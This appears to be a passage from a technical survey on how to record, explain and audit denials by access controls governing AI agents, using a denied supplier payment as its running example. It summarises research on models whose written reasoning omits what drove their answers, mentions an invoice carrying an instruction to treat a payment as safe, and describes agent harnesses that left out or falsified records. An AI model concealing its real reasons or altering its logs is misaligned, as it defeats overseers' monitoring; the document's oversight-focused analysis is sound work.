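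Copying values into a receipt also creates a risk that the receipt won't match the log entry. Zhou tested the verification software on 13 cases, most of which had a valid signature but a deliberate inconsistency. It gave the expected result in eight. In the other five, it accepted a receipt whose decision, tool, reason, matched rule or timestamp contradicted the entry. After Zhou added the missing comparisons, the software gave the expected result in all 13 cases.

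CATP also behaved as expected in 29 command-line scenarios and in eight trials with the real Claude Code and Codex programs. In these trials, a script chose the tool calls. The policy denied half of them, and none of the denied actions took effect. The checks added a median of about 85 milliseconds to each call. Zhou built and tested the system alone, and the 13 cases can't rule out other missing comparisons. In a separate test, the Codex version gave the same hash to two commands with different arguments because it joined the arguments with spaces before hashing.

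CATP's log entry has no listed field for values from outside the request. This may be enough for its own rules, which mostly concern commands and file paths. But for buyer-7, such an entry would identify version 12 and the payment, not the 6,100 euros or S's missing approval. A company could extend the design by storing the decision inputs at the same moment as the two hashes. It would also have to keep the policy files, since the log contains only their hashes. It may also need to store the full text of denied actions separately, because Zhou's trials required CATP to save the full text only for allowed actions.

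### Decisions made by a model

Some controls use a language model to judge whether a request is suspicious. Exact replay may then fail, because the model can produce different outputs from the same text, and the provider may change or withdraw the model.

The company can still treat the model's answer like an answer from an outside service. The record would hold the model's exact version and settings, the full text it received, including its instructions, and its answer. Suppose a model gives S's invoice a suspicion score of 0.83, and the policy denies any payment that scores above 0.80. Replay can confirm that 0.83 exceeds the limit, but not that the model would give the same score again. Agent-Lock avoids this problem by letting the model propose actions but using fixed rules to decide whether to allow them.

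*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also separates checking a saved record from rerunning the agent. The paper covers answers with citations, not denials, but its receipts similarly record which version of a source the agent used and what access the agent had. Checking a record took 1.31 milliseconds, while a rerun took 16.88 seconds, almost 13,000 times as long. If the difference is similar for denials, a company could check every record routinely and rerun the model only when someone disputes a decision. The reruns in the main test matched the originals, but the setup was deterministic, so this is weak evidence that a commercial model would repeat its answers.

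Hu and colleagues also distinguish between whether a record is intact and whether its content is right. In all 16 trials, misleading claims passed a simple word-matching test although nobody had tampered with the records. Similarly, an unaltered score of 0.83 doesn't show that S's invoice was suspicious.

If the same model version is still available, an investigator can run it several times on the recorded text. Nine denials in ten runs would suggest the original answer was typical, while five would suggest the payment could easily have gone through. If the provider has withdrawn that version, the investigator has only the stored answer.

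## Reasoning: naming the rule or threshold that caused the denial

An investigator can use the policy version and the decision inputs to work out why the control denied buyer-7's payment, but Dana and the finance team would rather read the reason than work it out. People use "reason" to mean three different things, though, and a single text field with that name could hold any of them.

### Three things called a reason

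"Reasoning" can mean the rule that produced the denial, such as rule 2, which requires an approved payee. It can also mean the purpose of that rule, which in this case might be to prevent payments to fake suppliers, or an explanation that a person or a language model writes afterwards, such as "This payment looked like invoice fraud."

The three don't always match. Suppose S is a genuine supplier that nobody had approved yet. Rule 2 still caused the denial, but its purpose didn't require one, and the sentence about fraud is false. An employee who read only that sentence might open a fraud investigation, while one who saw "rule 2" would check the payee list.

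The denial record should identify the rule by its number and policy version. The rule's purpose belongs in the policy's documentation, where anyone with the rule number can look it up. If every record repeated "prevents payments to fake suppliers", a reader could mistake it for a finding that the supplier was fake. Any written explanation needs its own field, with the name of whoever or whatever wrote it.

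### Explicit and default denials

A control can deny an action because a rule forbids it (an explicit denial) or because no rule allows it (a default denial). *Troubleshoot access denied error messages*, from the documentation for Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, makes the same distinction and calls a default denial "implicit".

Suppose rule 1 of the payment policy allows purchasing agents to pay suppliers, while rules 2 and 5 forbid any payment that doesn't meet their conditions. Buyer-7's denial is then explicit. If buyer-7 had asked to delete a supplier's account and no rule mentioned deletion, the denial would be a default one. After a default denial, there is no rule to satisfy, so someone would have to write one to allow the action.

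When rules disagree, the decision point needs a method for combining their results. OASIS (2013), a standards body, defines several in version 3.0 of XACML (eXtensible Access Control Markup Language), a standard language for access policies. For buyer-7's payment, rule 1 returns permit and rules 2 and 5 return deny. The verdict depends on the method:

| Combining method | How it works | Verdict for buyer-7 |
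|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | One deny is enough; rules may run in any order | Deny, from rule 2 or rule 5 |
| Ordered-deny-overrides | The same, but in the order of the policy | Deny, from rule 2 |
| Permit-unless-deny | One deny is enough; otherwise permit | Deny, from rule 2 or rule 5 |
| Permit-overrides | One permit is enough | Permit |
| Deny-unless-permit | One permit is enough; otherwise deny | Permit |
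| First-applicable | The first rule that applies decides | Permit, from rule 1 |

Three of the six methods for combining rule results would have allowed the payment. A record that lists each rule's result is therefore incomplete unless it also names the combining method or the policy version identifies that method.

Under the standard's deny-overrides procedure, evaluation stops at the first deny. Since the rules may run in any order, the company could log rule 2 for buyer-7's payment today and rule 5 for an identical payment tomorrow. With the ordered method, the company would log the same rule each time, but evaluation would still stop at rule 2. Software can evaluate every rule and still comply with the standard, as long as it returns the same result.

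XACML has two features that could supply the reason for a denial, but neither is quite enough. A decision point may be able to return a list of the policies that applied to a request, with the exact version of each. The list doesn't identify rules, however, and it includes policies that would have permitted the request. For buyer-7, it would contain version 12 of the payment policy but not mention rule 2 or rule 5. The other feature is advice, extra information that a policy author can attach to a rule, such as "payee not approved" for rule 2 and "daily cap exceeded" for rule 5. But OASIS warns that the advice returned under deny-overrides is not deterministic, because it depends on which rules ran before evaluation ended.

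### Denials with no deny verdict

Besides permit and deny, an XACML decision point can return "NotApplicable" or "Indeterminate". "NotApplicable" means that no policy applies to the request, and "Indeterminate" means that the decision point could not evaluate it, for example because a value was missing.

OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft successor to XACML, gives an example of a denial that no rule caused. A medical company's only rule permits any action by a person with a company email address. A patient with a different address asks to read his own record. The rule doesn't apply, so the decision point returns only NotApplicable. A "deny-biased" enforcement point, which allows an action only if the decision is a permit, then denies the request.

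The decision point's log would contain no deny for this request, so a search for denials would miss it. The record should hold both the decision point's result and what the enforcement point did with it.

Deny-unless-permit can also hide errors, because the decision point returns deny whenever no rule returns permit, even if a rule failed to run. If rule 1 crashed because the staff directory was down, the denial would look the same as one for an agent with no permission to pay anyone. An administrator might then give buyer-7 new permissions when the directory only needed a restart. The record should list any rule that ended in an error, even if the final verdict was an ordinary deny.

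### How Cedar reports the determining rules

Cedar is a policy language that AWS uses in several services, including its control for agents' tool calls. It calls each rule a policy, and each policy either permits or forbids something. According to Cedar's documentation, the decision point evaluates a request in this way:

1. It evaluates every policy, and each one returns true, false or an error.
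2. If any forbid policy is true, the verdict is deny.
3. Otherwise, if any permit policy is true, the verdict is allow.
4. If no policy is true, the verdict is deny.

Cedar's reply includes a list of determining policies. After an explicit denial, the list contains every forbid policy that was true, so the list for buyer-7's denial would include both rule 2 and rule 5. According to AWS, the order of evaluation does not affect the verdict. Cedar's list is a better source for a denial record than XACML's because it leaves out policies that had no part in the denial.

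After a default denial, the list is empty. Whether buyer-7's denial is explicit or default depends on how the author wrote the policy. Here are the two rules as forbid policies:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
unless { resource.approved };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.totalToday > 10000 };
```

The author could instead put both conditions into the policy that permits payments:

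```
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { resource.approved && context.totalToday <= 10000 };
```

If the first version also has a general permit for payments, both versions allow and deny the same payments. But under the second version, buyer-7's denial has no determining policy, and the reply mentions neither the payee list nor the cap.

An example policy in AWS's documentation for agents permits an agent to process refunds only when the amount is below $500. If that were the only relevant policy, a request for $600 would result in a default denial, and the list of determining policies would be empty.

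Classmethod's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, a post on a technology company's blog, shows the log entry from a test in which AWS's agent gateway denied a tool call. The entry gives the cause as "Policy evaluation denied due to no determining policies", which could mean either that nobody had ever permitted the tool or that one argument was slightly too high.

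An operator can fill this gap by writing important limits as forbid policies, so that Cedar names them, or by recording the permit policies that came closest to matching, with the condition that failed in each. For buyer-7, the second option would mean recording the single permit policy and both of its conditions. A large company may have hundreds of permit policies, so it makes sense to record only those for the same action.

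Cedar skips any policy that ends in an error, but includes the policy's identifier and the error details in its reply. Cedar's designers considered and rejected denying every request when a policy fails, because one faulty policy could then block an application that had been working with 100 others. But skipping a faulty permit policy can cause a default denial. The list of determining policies is empty in that case too, and only the error details show what went wrong, so a denial record based on Cedar should always copy them.

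### AWS access-denied messages

AWS controls access to its own cloud services with a separate system, Identity and Access Management (IAM). An IAM policy is a document that can hold many statements, and several types of policy can apply to one request. For example, an organisation can set limits for all its accounts, and an account's administrator can set further limits for one user.

Most of the error messages distinguish the two kinds of denial. After an explicit denial, the message contains the phrase "with an explicit deny in a" followed by the type of policy. After a default denial, the message is that no policy of a certain type allows the action. AWS notes that some services don't support this format, so a program that searches the text for the reason will sometimes find none.

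Since early 2026, AWS has been adding the identifier of the denying policy to these messages, service by service. AWS's *Enhanced access denied error messages with policy ARNs* explains that administrators previously had to check every policy of the given type to find the one responsible. The new messages include the identifier only if the request comes from the same account or organisation as the policy, and they never include the policy's content. A reader still has to open the policy and find the statement that denied the action. If someone has edited the policy since, that statement may be gone, so anyone who copies the message into a denial record should add the policy's version.

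The messages are also incomplete when several policies deny the same request. They name only one policy type and don't show how many policies of that type denied the request. AWS tells users to fix the problem, retry, and repeat if they get another denial.

AWS also offers a diagnostic script that gives more detail. According to AWS, it retrieves the logged denials for a user or role, examines the attached policies, and lists those that caused the denials. If the script reads the current policies, it could list one that did not exist at the time of the denial.

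### When two rules fail at once

Under the but-for test, a common way to identify causes, a factor is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. Rule 5 would still have denied buyer-7's payment if S had been on the approved list, and rule 2 would still have denied it if the amount had been within the cap. The test therefore gives the odd result that neither failure caused the denial.

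| S approved? | Amount | Day's total | Rule 2 | Rule 5 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 4,800 euros | 10,900 euros | Fails | Fails | Deny |
| Yes | 4,800 euros | 10,900 euros | Passes | Fails | Deny |
| No | 3,900 euros | 10,000 euros | Fails | Passes | Deny |
| Yes | 3,900 euros | 10,000 euros | Passes | Passes | Allow |

The test fails because either broken rule was enough for a denial. A better test is whether each failure alone would have led to a denial. Here both would have, so the record should name both.

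The but-for test is still useful within a single rule. Suppose another rule denied payments above 1,000 euros to suppliers less than a month old. If an agent tried to pay 4,800 euros to a new supplier, neither the amount nor the supplier's age would be enough alone to cause the denial, but changing either would prevent it, so the test correctly identifies both as causes. An investigator can apply the test to each condition if the record contains the rule and the values checked against it.

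If the company's decision point stops at the first failure, its record will contain only rule 2. An employee reads it, checks that S is genuine, and gets S approved. Buyer-7 asks again, and the control denies the payment under rule 5. The company has lost time, and the employee may suspect that the approval didn't work. Anyone who counts denials by rule will also get a misleading total for rule 5, because it omits payments that broke rule 5 but were denied under rule 2 first. A manager could conclude from that total that the daily cap was no longer needed.

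Listing every failed rule avoids these problems, but the decision point has to keep evaluating rules after one failure has settled the verdict. The extra work is negligible for rules that compare two numbers, but a rule that queries an outside screening service could add a second and a fee. Some rules also can't run after an earlier failure. A rule about the country of the payee's bank, for example, has nothing to check if the company has no bank details for S.

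Listing every failed rule is practical for at least some agent systems, since AWS reports that its agent gateway evaluates all policies before it replies to a tool call. Where speed matters, the enforcement point could stop the action at once while the decision point checks the remaining rules in the background. It would have to check them against the values from the moment of the denial, or the list could mix failures from two different states.

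Whichever method a company uses, the record should mark each relevant rule as passed, failed, errored, or not evaluated. "Not evaluated" is the most important status because, without it, an employee who saw only rule 2 in the list of failures would reasonably assume that buyer-7 was within the cap.

### The smallest set of changes

A list of failed rules doesn't tell Dana how to get the invoice paid. For that, she needs a set of changes that would turn the verdict into allow, with no unnecessary changes in it. One such set is to approve S and pay at most 3,900 euros, because 10,000 minus 6,100 leaves 3,900. But there are others:

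| Changes | What else they would allow |
|---|---|
| Approve S; pay at most 3,900 euros today | Later payments to S |
| Approve S; pay the 4,800 euros tomorrow, if that day's total permits | Later payments to S |
| Approve S; raise the cap to 10,900 euros | Later payments to S, and 900 euros more a day for every agent |
| Switch off rules 2 and 5 | Payments of any amount to anyone |

Each set contains two changes, and both are needed to unblock the payment. The number of changes is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous they are. Software that suggests fixes should rank them by how much extra access they would give, and should probably never suggest switching off a rule.

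Finding these sets can take a lot of computing, because 20 possible changes make about a million combinations. A program can try the smallest combinations first, and only 210 of them contain one or two changes. Shen and colleagues report that their Multiview tool diagnoses a server's denial and suggests fixes within one minute. That is fast enough for an employee who has opened a denial record, but too slow for a control that has to answer thousands of requests. It makes sense to record the failed rules and their values immediately and calculate fixes only when somebody asks.

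A suggested fix also goes out of date. The figure of 3,900 euros is correct only while the day's total is 6,100. If another payment of 500 euros goes through, the figure falls to 3,400. The suggestion should therefore include a timestamp for the values it is based on. Similarly, when an XACML decision point reports which values it was missing, OASIS does not guarantee that supplying them will satisfy the policy.

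The larger risk is that a fix makes it too easy to allow something the control was right to stop. *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?* (Xu, Naing et al., 2017) reports anecdotal evidence that administrators often grant too much access after a denial. Better information reduced this mistake in the SecLog and Multiview trials, but all the users in those trials were legitimate. If S is a fraud, "Approve S" is bad advice, even though it correctly describes what would let the payment through.

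A record can reduce the risk by stating the condition instead of giving an instruction. A reader may be more likely to ask why after seeing "S was not on the approved list" than after seeing "Approve S to continue", which they may just click. If the system offers fixes, a person who can judge the supplier should see them before the agent does. Whether to hide the reason from the requester is a separate decision.

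### Fields for a threshold denial

Rule 5 compares a number with a limit. If the record contains only "daily cap exceeded", a payment one euro over the cap has the same entry as a payment a million euros over it. The record should contain the measured value, the threshold, the direction of the comparison, and the version of both numbers.

The direction of the comparison includes whether a value equal to the limit is allowed. Rule 5 allows a total of exactly 10,000 euros, so its comparison is "deny if greater than". The refund policy in AWS's example permits only amounts below 500 dollars, so it does not permit a refund of exactly 500. Without the direction, a reader who sees a value of 500 and a threshold of 500 cannot tell whether the control worked. Rounding causes a similar problem. A score of 0.7504 exceeds a limit of 0.75, but a log that keeps two decimals would show 0.75 for both, so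 the record should keep the value exactly as the decision point compared it.

The threshold needs its own version because companies often store limits outside the policy, in a settings file or a database. A manager could raise the cap to 12,000 euros and the policy would still be version 12. The measured value needs a version too, because the way it is calculated can change. If an update to the ledger software started counting pending payments, the same day's spending could rise from 6,100 to 7,000 euros with no new purchase.

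The same fields work for a score from a machine-learning model. In a variant of the example, S is an approved payee and buyer-7 has spent nothing that day. A risk model scores the payment at 0.81, and the policy denies any payment that scores above 0.75.

| Field | Daily cap | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Measured value | 10,900 euros (6,100 spent plus 4,800 requested) | 0.81 |
| Threshold | 10,000 euros | 0.75 |
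| Comparison | Deny if greater | Deny if greater |
| Version of the measured value | Version of the ledger's method for the daily total | Version of the model, its settings and its instructions |
| Version of the threshold | Policy version 12 | Policy version 12 |

The model's version is especially important because a score of 0.81 from one model could mean something quite different from 0.81 from its successor. If the company replaced the model and kept the limit of 0.75, denials could double even though the payments were no riskier. An investigator could spot this by comparing the denial rates before and after the change, but only if the records contain the version.

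### The score and the model's explanation

In the variant, the payment is denied because its score of 0.81 exceeds the 0.75 threshold. A language model that scores payments can also write an explanation, such as "The supplier recently changed its bank details and the invoice demands urgent payment." That explanation is a separate claim about why the score was high, and it could be false even if the score and the denial are both correct.

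An investigator can check the supplier file to confirm the part of the claim that says S changed its bank details, but has to examine the model to confirm that the change raised the score.

*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training models to be consistent with their own statements, describes a way to test the second part. The tester rewrites the prompt to change the factors that the model's text called decisive, then checks whether the model behaves as the text implied. For buyer-7's payment, the investigator could restore the old bank details, remove the word "urgent" and run the model again. If the score fell to 0.40, the explanation would be plausible. If it stayed at 0.81, something else probably drove the score. If it fell to 0.78, the two factors may have contributed, but they don't account for the denial, because 0.78 is still above the limit. The investigator should repeat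 each run several times, since scores can vary between identical runs.

The record should also state whether the model wrote its explanation before or after the score. A language model writes its output in sequence, so an explanation written after the score can't have influenced it, while text written before the score, often called a chain of thought, might have.

### Experiments on stated reasons

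Researchers call a model's stated reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. Several have tested this by asking a model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint in the prompt that points to one option, such as a remark that an authority figure prefers it. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

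Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), their hints systematically influenced models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them. Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to newer models that write long reasoning before they answer. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates may be different for current models.

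If a risk model behaved like this, the record could badly mislead an investigator. Suppose the invoice from S came with a forwarded note, perhaps from a competitor, that called the supplier suspicious, and the note raised the score. The explanation might mention the bank details but omit the note, which is what the investigator would most need to find.

Other experiments remove or alter the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes two tests that Lanham and colleagues developed in 2023. In one, called early answering, the researchers compare the model's answer without any reasoning to its answer after reasoning. If the two are identical, the model may not have needed the reasoning. In the other, they insert a mistake into the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model was probably not relying on that text.

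Reviews disagree about what these tests found. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* states that larger models generally did better, while *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites the same work as evidence that reasoning may be unfaithful "especially for larger models". Lanham and colleagues' own summary supports the second reading, reporting less faithful reasoning from larger models on most of their tasks. A company should therefore not assume that a more capable model gives more reliable explanations.

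*Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports that Boppana and colleagues (2026) found that a model's reasoning is often "performative", meaning that the model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer. Text that precedes a risk score could also be performative, so its position alone does not show that it influenced the score.

Some results are more favourable. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites two 2025 studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. *Lie to Me* describes a study which found that three reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, were substantially more faithful than comparable non-reasoning models. That study used only one kind of hint, in which the user suggests an answer, and one set of exam questions.

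How far this helps with denials depends on the task. A model may have to work in writing to check an invoice against ten clauses of a contract, and its text could be a fair account of what it did, but it may not need any written steps to give a short invoice a risk score. Nearly all this research used exam-style questions with known answers. None of the experiments above tested a security control, so their percentages don't estimate how often an explanation for a denied payment would be wrong.

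### Why keep the text

The model's explanation is worth keeping because it can give an investigator a lead. A claim about changed bank details, for example, takes a minute to check and may matter whether or not it drove the score. The explanation can also reveal an attack on the control itself. If it repeated an odd phrase from the invoice, such as an instruction to treat the payment as safe, an investigator would have a good reason to read the original invoice. The company may also have shown the explanation to Dana or to a human reviewer, in which case the record should contain what that person read before deciding what to do.

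*Lie to Me* describes research that separates the faithfulness of a model's reasoning from its monitorability, which is whether someone can use the reasoning to monitor the model. Reasoning can appear faithful and still leave out a key factor, and the omission can be hard to notice. An investigator who finds a suspicious statement in the text therefore has grounds to look further, but finding none doesn't show that nothing was wrong.

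These uses don't require anyone to believe the explanation, so the company can keep it if the label warns that it may be wrong. "Model-written explanation, unverified" would be a better field name than "reason". The record should also include the model's version, whether the explanation was written before or after the score, and the result of any later test. Reasoning models produce a chain of thought and a final answer that may contain its own explanation. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) is about differences in faithfulness between the two, so the label should also state which one the field holds.

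Reports that count denials by cause should use the rule and threshold, not the model's explanation. Otherwise, if a model often writes "urgent payment" in its explanations, urgency could look like the company's most common reason for denying payments, even though no policy rule mentions it.

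## Keeping denial records intact and complete

A denial record is useful only if it reaches the log and stays there unaltered. A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries since the system wrote them, so it loses integrity if someone edits the amount in buyer-7's record. A log is complete if it contains every event the system should have recorded. If the gateway never writes buyer-7's entry, the log is incomplete, although every entry in it may be genuine.

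Most cryptographic tools for logs protect integrity. Some can also reveal that someone has deleted an entry, but none can reveal an event that the gateway never recorded.

### Hash chains and checkpoints

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry covers the entry itself and the hash before it. If H is the hash function and | joins two pieces of data, the hash of entry n is:

```
h(n) = H( h(n-1) | entry n )
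```

Suppose buyer-7's denial is entry 500 in a log of 2,000. An intruder who changes the amount has to replace h(500), which makes h(501) wrong, and so on to the end of the log. But an intruder who can write to the whole log can recompute all 1,501 hashes almost instantly, and the altered chain will pass every check.

To catch this, the company needs a checkpoint, a signed note of the latest hash and the number of entries at a given time. Another party, such as an outside auditor, has to hold it, because an intruder could replace a checkpoint kept next to the log. The checkpoint also exposes a shortened log. The first 1,990 entries of a chain form a valid chain on their own, so without a checkpoint nobody could tell that the last ten were gone.

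A checkpoint protects only the entries written before it. If the company sends one every hour, an intruder who breaks in at 10:30 can rewrite buyer-7's denial from 10:05, and the 11:00 checkpoint will cover the false version. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach design for this kind of insider. They aim to keep events from before the logger turned malicious tamper-evident, even though nobody knows when it turned.

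### Merkle trees

Hash chains are slow to check. An auditor who holds only the latest checkpoint has to recompute the whole chain to confirm that it contains the first of 1,048,576 entries. A Merkle tree reduces this to 20 hashes.

The tree in transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* has four records. The log hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, called the tree head:

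```
a = H(record 1)    b = H(record 2)    c = H(record 3)    d = H(record 4)
e = H(a | b)       f = H(c | d)
head = H(e | f)
```

If buyer-7's denial is record 3, the proof that the tree includes it consists of the hashes d and e. The auditor hashes the record to get c, combines c with d to get f, combines e with f, and compares the result with the head in the checkpoint. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of four records needs two hashes and a log of 1,048,576 (2 to the power of 20) needs 20. At 32 bytes per hash, the 20-hash proof is 640 bytes long, and the auditor doesn't have to see anyone else's record.

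The log can also produce a consistency proof, which shows that today's tree still contains yesterday's entries unchanged and in the same order. Crosby and Wallach require both kinds of proof from a logger and rely on auditors to keep asking for them. In their 2009 benchmarks, the logger recorded more than 1,750 events a second and answered more than 8,000 audits a second, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle for a payment gateway today.

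### Receipts from a transparency service

A company can send its records to an outside log instead of sending only checkpoints. Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) is an IETF design for such logs, published in June 2026 as RFC 9943. Its authors, Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, call the operator of the log a transparency service. They wrote the design with software suppliers in mind, but it accepts any signed statement. For buyer-7's denial, it would work like this:

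1. The gateway signs the denial record. If the record is too large or too sensitive to send, the gateway can sign a statement over its hash instead.
2. The gateway sends the signed statement to the transparency service.
3. The service checks the signature and applies its registration policy, which sets the conditions for accepting a statement.
4. The service adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt, a signed proof that the log contains it.

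Anyone who has the service's public key can check the receipt offline. If an auditor holds a copy, the company can no longer claim that the denial never happened.

A record can have a receipt and still be false. According to Birkholz and colleagues, registration proves only that the issuer produced the statement, and an issuer can register some statements and withhold others. The log's order may also differ from the order in which the gateway signed its records, so investigators should not treat an entry's position as the time of the denial.

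The service could also cheat by showing different logs to different people, which is called equivocation. One defence is a witness, a separate party that signs the same checkpoints. In *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging*, Alshammari and Bahsi (2026) check for a witness's signature on the evidence for each message between agents. The same administrators controlled the log's key and the witness's key in their prototype, so the test shows that the signature check works but not that the witness was independent.

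### One outcome for every attempt

A receipt covers one entry and doesn't show whether others are missing. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes a rule that would expose some missing entries. This individual draft, last revised in October 2026, covers AI systems that refuse to generate content, such as images. According to the draft, in a January 2026 incident the image generator Grok produced millions of harmful images while its provider maintained that moderation was working, and outsiders had no way to check.

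Under the rule, the system records each request as an attempt before any safety evaluation begins. Each attempt must then have exactly one outcome, which is a denial, a completion or an error:

```
attempts = denials + completions + errors
```

If the operator later leaves out an awkward outcome, the attempt remains on record, and an auditor can ask what happened to it. An outcome without an attempt suggests a fabricated record or a logging failure.

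Suppose a system records 1,000 attempts, and someone then deletes one attempt together with its denial:

| | Attempts | Denials | Completions | Errors | Sum of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original log | 1,000 | 30 | 960 | 10 | 1,000 |
| After the deletion | 999 | 29 | 960 | 10 | 999 |

The equation still holds after the deletion, so checking it cannot detect the loss. Kamimura notes this and adds that finding such a deletion requires a commitment to the whole set, such as the transparency service's own log or a batch with a fixed number of events. In the example, the full set has 2,000 entries, counting attempts and outcomes. If an outside party holds a tree head for 2,000 entries and the company can produce only 1,998, two are missing, but their contents cannot be recovered from the tree head.

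The totals can also balance by accident. If one attempt has two outcomes and another has none, the sum is still 1,000, so an auditor has to match each outcome to its attempt by identifier.

The commitment covers only what the company has already registered. Kamimura suggests registering about once a day for a basic deployment. If buyer-7's request arrived at 10:05 and the company registered its records at midnight, someone would have almost 14 hours to remove the records of the attempt and the denial together. Kamimura's strictest suggestion is to register within seconds.

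Kamimura also acknowledges that the rule can't detect a system that bypasses logging entirely, or one whose operator colludes with the transparency service. Transparency services don't check the equation, so auditors have to. In an earlier version of the draft, Kamimura claimed that recording the attempt first "prevents" selective logging, but the October version claims only that doing so makes some selective logging detectable. Kamimura knows of no external implementation. Kamimura's own organisation has published a proof of concept, but nobody has assessed it against the draft's record format.

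### From refused content to denied actions

The central idea applies easily to denied actions. The gateway would record buyer-7's request on arrival, before querying the decision point, and add the denial later with the attempt's identifier. It would also be a better recorder than the AI system in Kamimura's draft, which logs its own refusals. Buyer-7 doesn't control the gateway, so it can't suppress the record of the attempt once the request has arrived.

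The list of outcomes needs changing, because a request for an image ends when the system produces the image or declines, while a control can allow a payment that then times out. It would be clearer to count decisions and results separately:

```
attempts        = denials + allowed actions + decision errors
allowed actions = completions + failures + unknown results
```

In the example, the ten errors might be five decision errors, four failed payments and one payment whose result nobody knows yet. The first line is then 1,000 = 30 + 965 + 5, and the second is 965 = 960 + 4 + 1.

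An attempt may stay open for days, for example when a payment needs a manager's approval. Kamimura asks implementers to document how long outcomes can take. The gateway should mark an attempt that is waiting for approval so that it isn't mistaken for one whose outcome was lost.

The contents of the record also have to change. Kamimura's draft requires a hash of the prompt and forbids storing the prompt itself, partly to keep harmful content out of the log. A reviewer who had only the hash couldn't see the recipient or the amount. The draft makes the policy identifier and the reason optional and has no field for the determining rule, although its format allows extra fields.

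### Why a log cannot show its own completeness

An attempt that nobody logged escapes every check described so far. Zhao and colleagues prove that signatures cannot solve this problem. Applied to buyer-7's company, their argument runs as follows:

1. The company claims that its March log contains every denied payment.
2. In one possible March, the control denied 30 payments, and the log contains all 30.
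3. In another possible March, the control denied 31 payments, and the company left one out.
4. The log is identical in both cases. So are its signatures, its hash chain and any checkpoint, because the company made all of them from the entries it chose to write.
5. A method that reads only this log must return the same verdict both times. "Complete" would be wrong in one case and "incomplete" in the other, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable".

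Checking that a log is complete requires a record that the audited party does not write. Financial auditors do this by tracing items from independent sources, such as third-party confirmations, into the company's books. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a signed agent log that lists three emails and passes every check, while the mail gateway lists four. They do not conclude that the agent sent the fourth, because a person may have used the same account.

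One denied payment missing from the log would refute the company's claim that the log is complete, but supporting the claim takes an independent record that would have shown any omission. Zhao and colleagues therefore want each deployment to name a second record-keeper for every kind of consequential action and to routinely check each record for entries missing from the other.

Their proof assumes that the audited party may omit events but never invents them. That assumption is a poor fit for denials, because a company that wants to show that its control works has a motive to invent them. Without the assumption, the company's log is weaker evidence that the recorded denials happened.

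Zhao and colleagues did not test their method, but measurements in *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fit the argument. *Hearsay* examines the records that agent harnesses, the software that runs agents and calls their tools, keep about themselves. The researchers added a hash chain to the record of a coding agent called aider, then made aider write falsely. It omitted a reply from the model in 14 runs and invented a sentence in another 14. The hash chain passed its check all 28 times, but a ledger of the traffic with the model, kept outside the harness, exposed all 28 false records.

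Unmodified SWE-agent had a similar fault. When a model's reply contained several tool calls, or an argument that the harness did not accept, SWE-agent refused the reply and asked for another, but recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one model. The resulting records looked complete but omitted attempts that had been stopped. These refusals concerned the reply's format and were not denials by a security control, but unrecorded denials would create the same problem.

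Comparing a record with a second one detects alterations better than careful reading does. When Dai and colleagues altered one detail in each of 115 records, the best AI reader flagged 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. A human panel detected 37% of the alterations. In a separate set of runs, automatic comparison with the outside ledger detected 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The study covered only short coding tasks, and the comparison works only if nobody can bypass or edit the ledger.

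### No bank statement for a denied payment

The bank statement is a second record of an allowed payment. A denied payment never reaches the bank, so the March statement is the same whether the control denied 30 payments, denied 31 or received no requests. The statement can contradict a denial record if the money went out anyway, but it can't confirm one. The mail gateway in the example from Zhao and colleagues would have the same limitation, because it logs the emails it delivers.

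Browsers can enforce the completeness of website certificate logs, but denial logs have no equivalent check. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling intend for browsers and other clients to eventually refuse any certificate missing from a public log. A certificate that its issuer failed to log would then be useless to the customer who bought it. A payment server could similarly require a receipt from the log before paying. But a denial takes effect without a receipt, so a company has no such incentive to log it.

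Whether a log is independent depends on what the auditor is checking. The gateway is independent of buyer-7, so the auditor can use the gateway's log to find denied requests missing from buyer-7's own log. To check whether the gateway itself records every denial, the auditor needs evidence from another party that saw the requests.

### Other records of the request

Buyer-7's software can log each request before sending it and keep the gateway's reply. If a request appears only in buyer-7's log and the gateway didn't sign a reply, the gateway may have lost the record, the network may have lost the request, or buyer-7 may never have sent it.

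Alshammari and Bahsi faced the same problem with messages between organisations. They require the receiver's signature as evidence that a message arrived, and do not accept successful transmission or a log entry. The gateway could likewise sign an acknowledgement as soon as a request arrives, before any decision. Buyer-7's company could then prove that the gateway's log was missing an attempt. But an intruder who has stolen buyer-7's key has no reason to keep a log, so the company is likely to lack this evidence after a key theft, when it needs it most.

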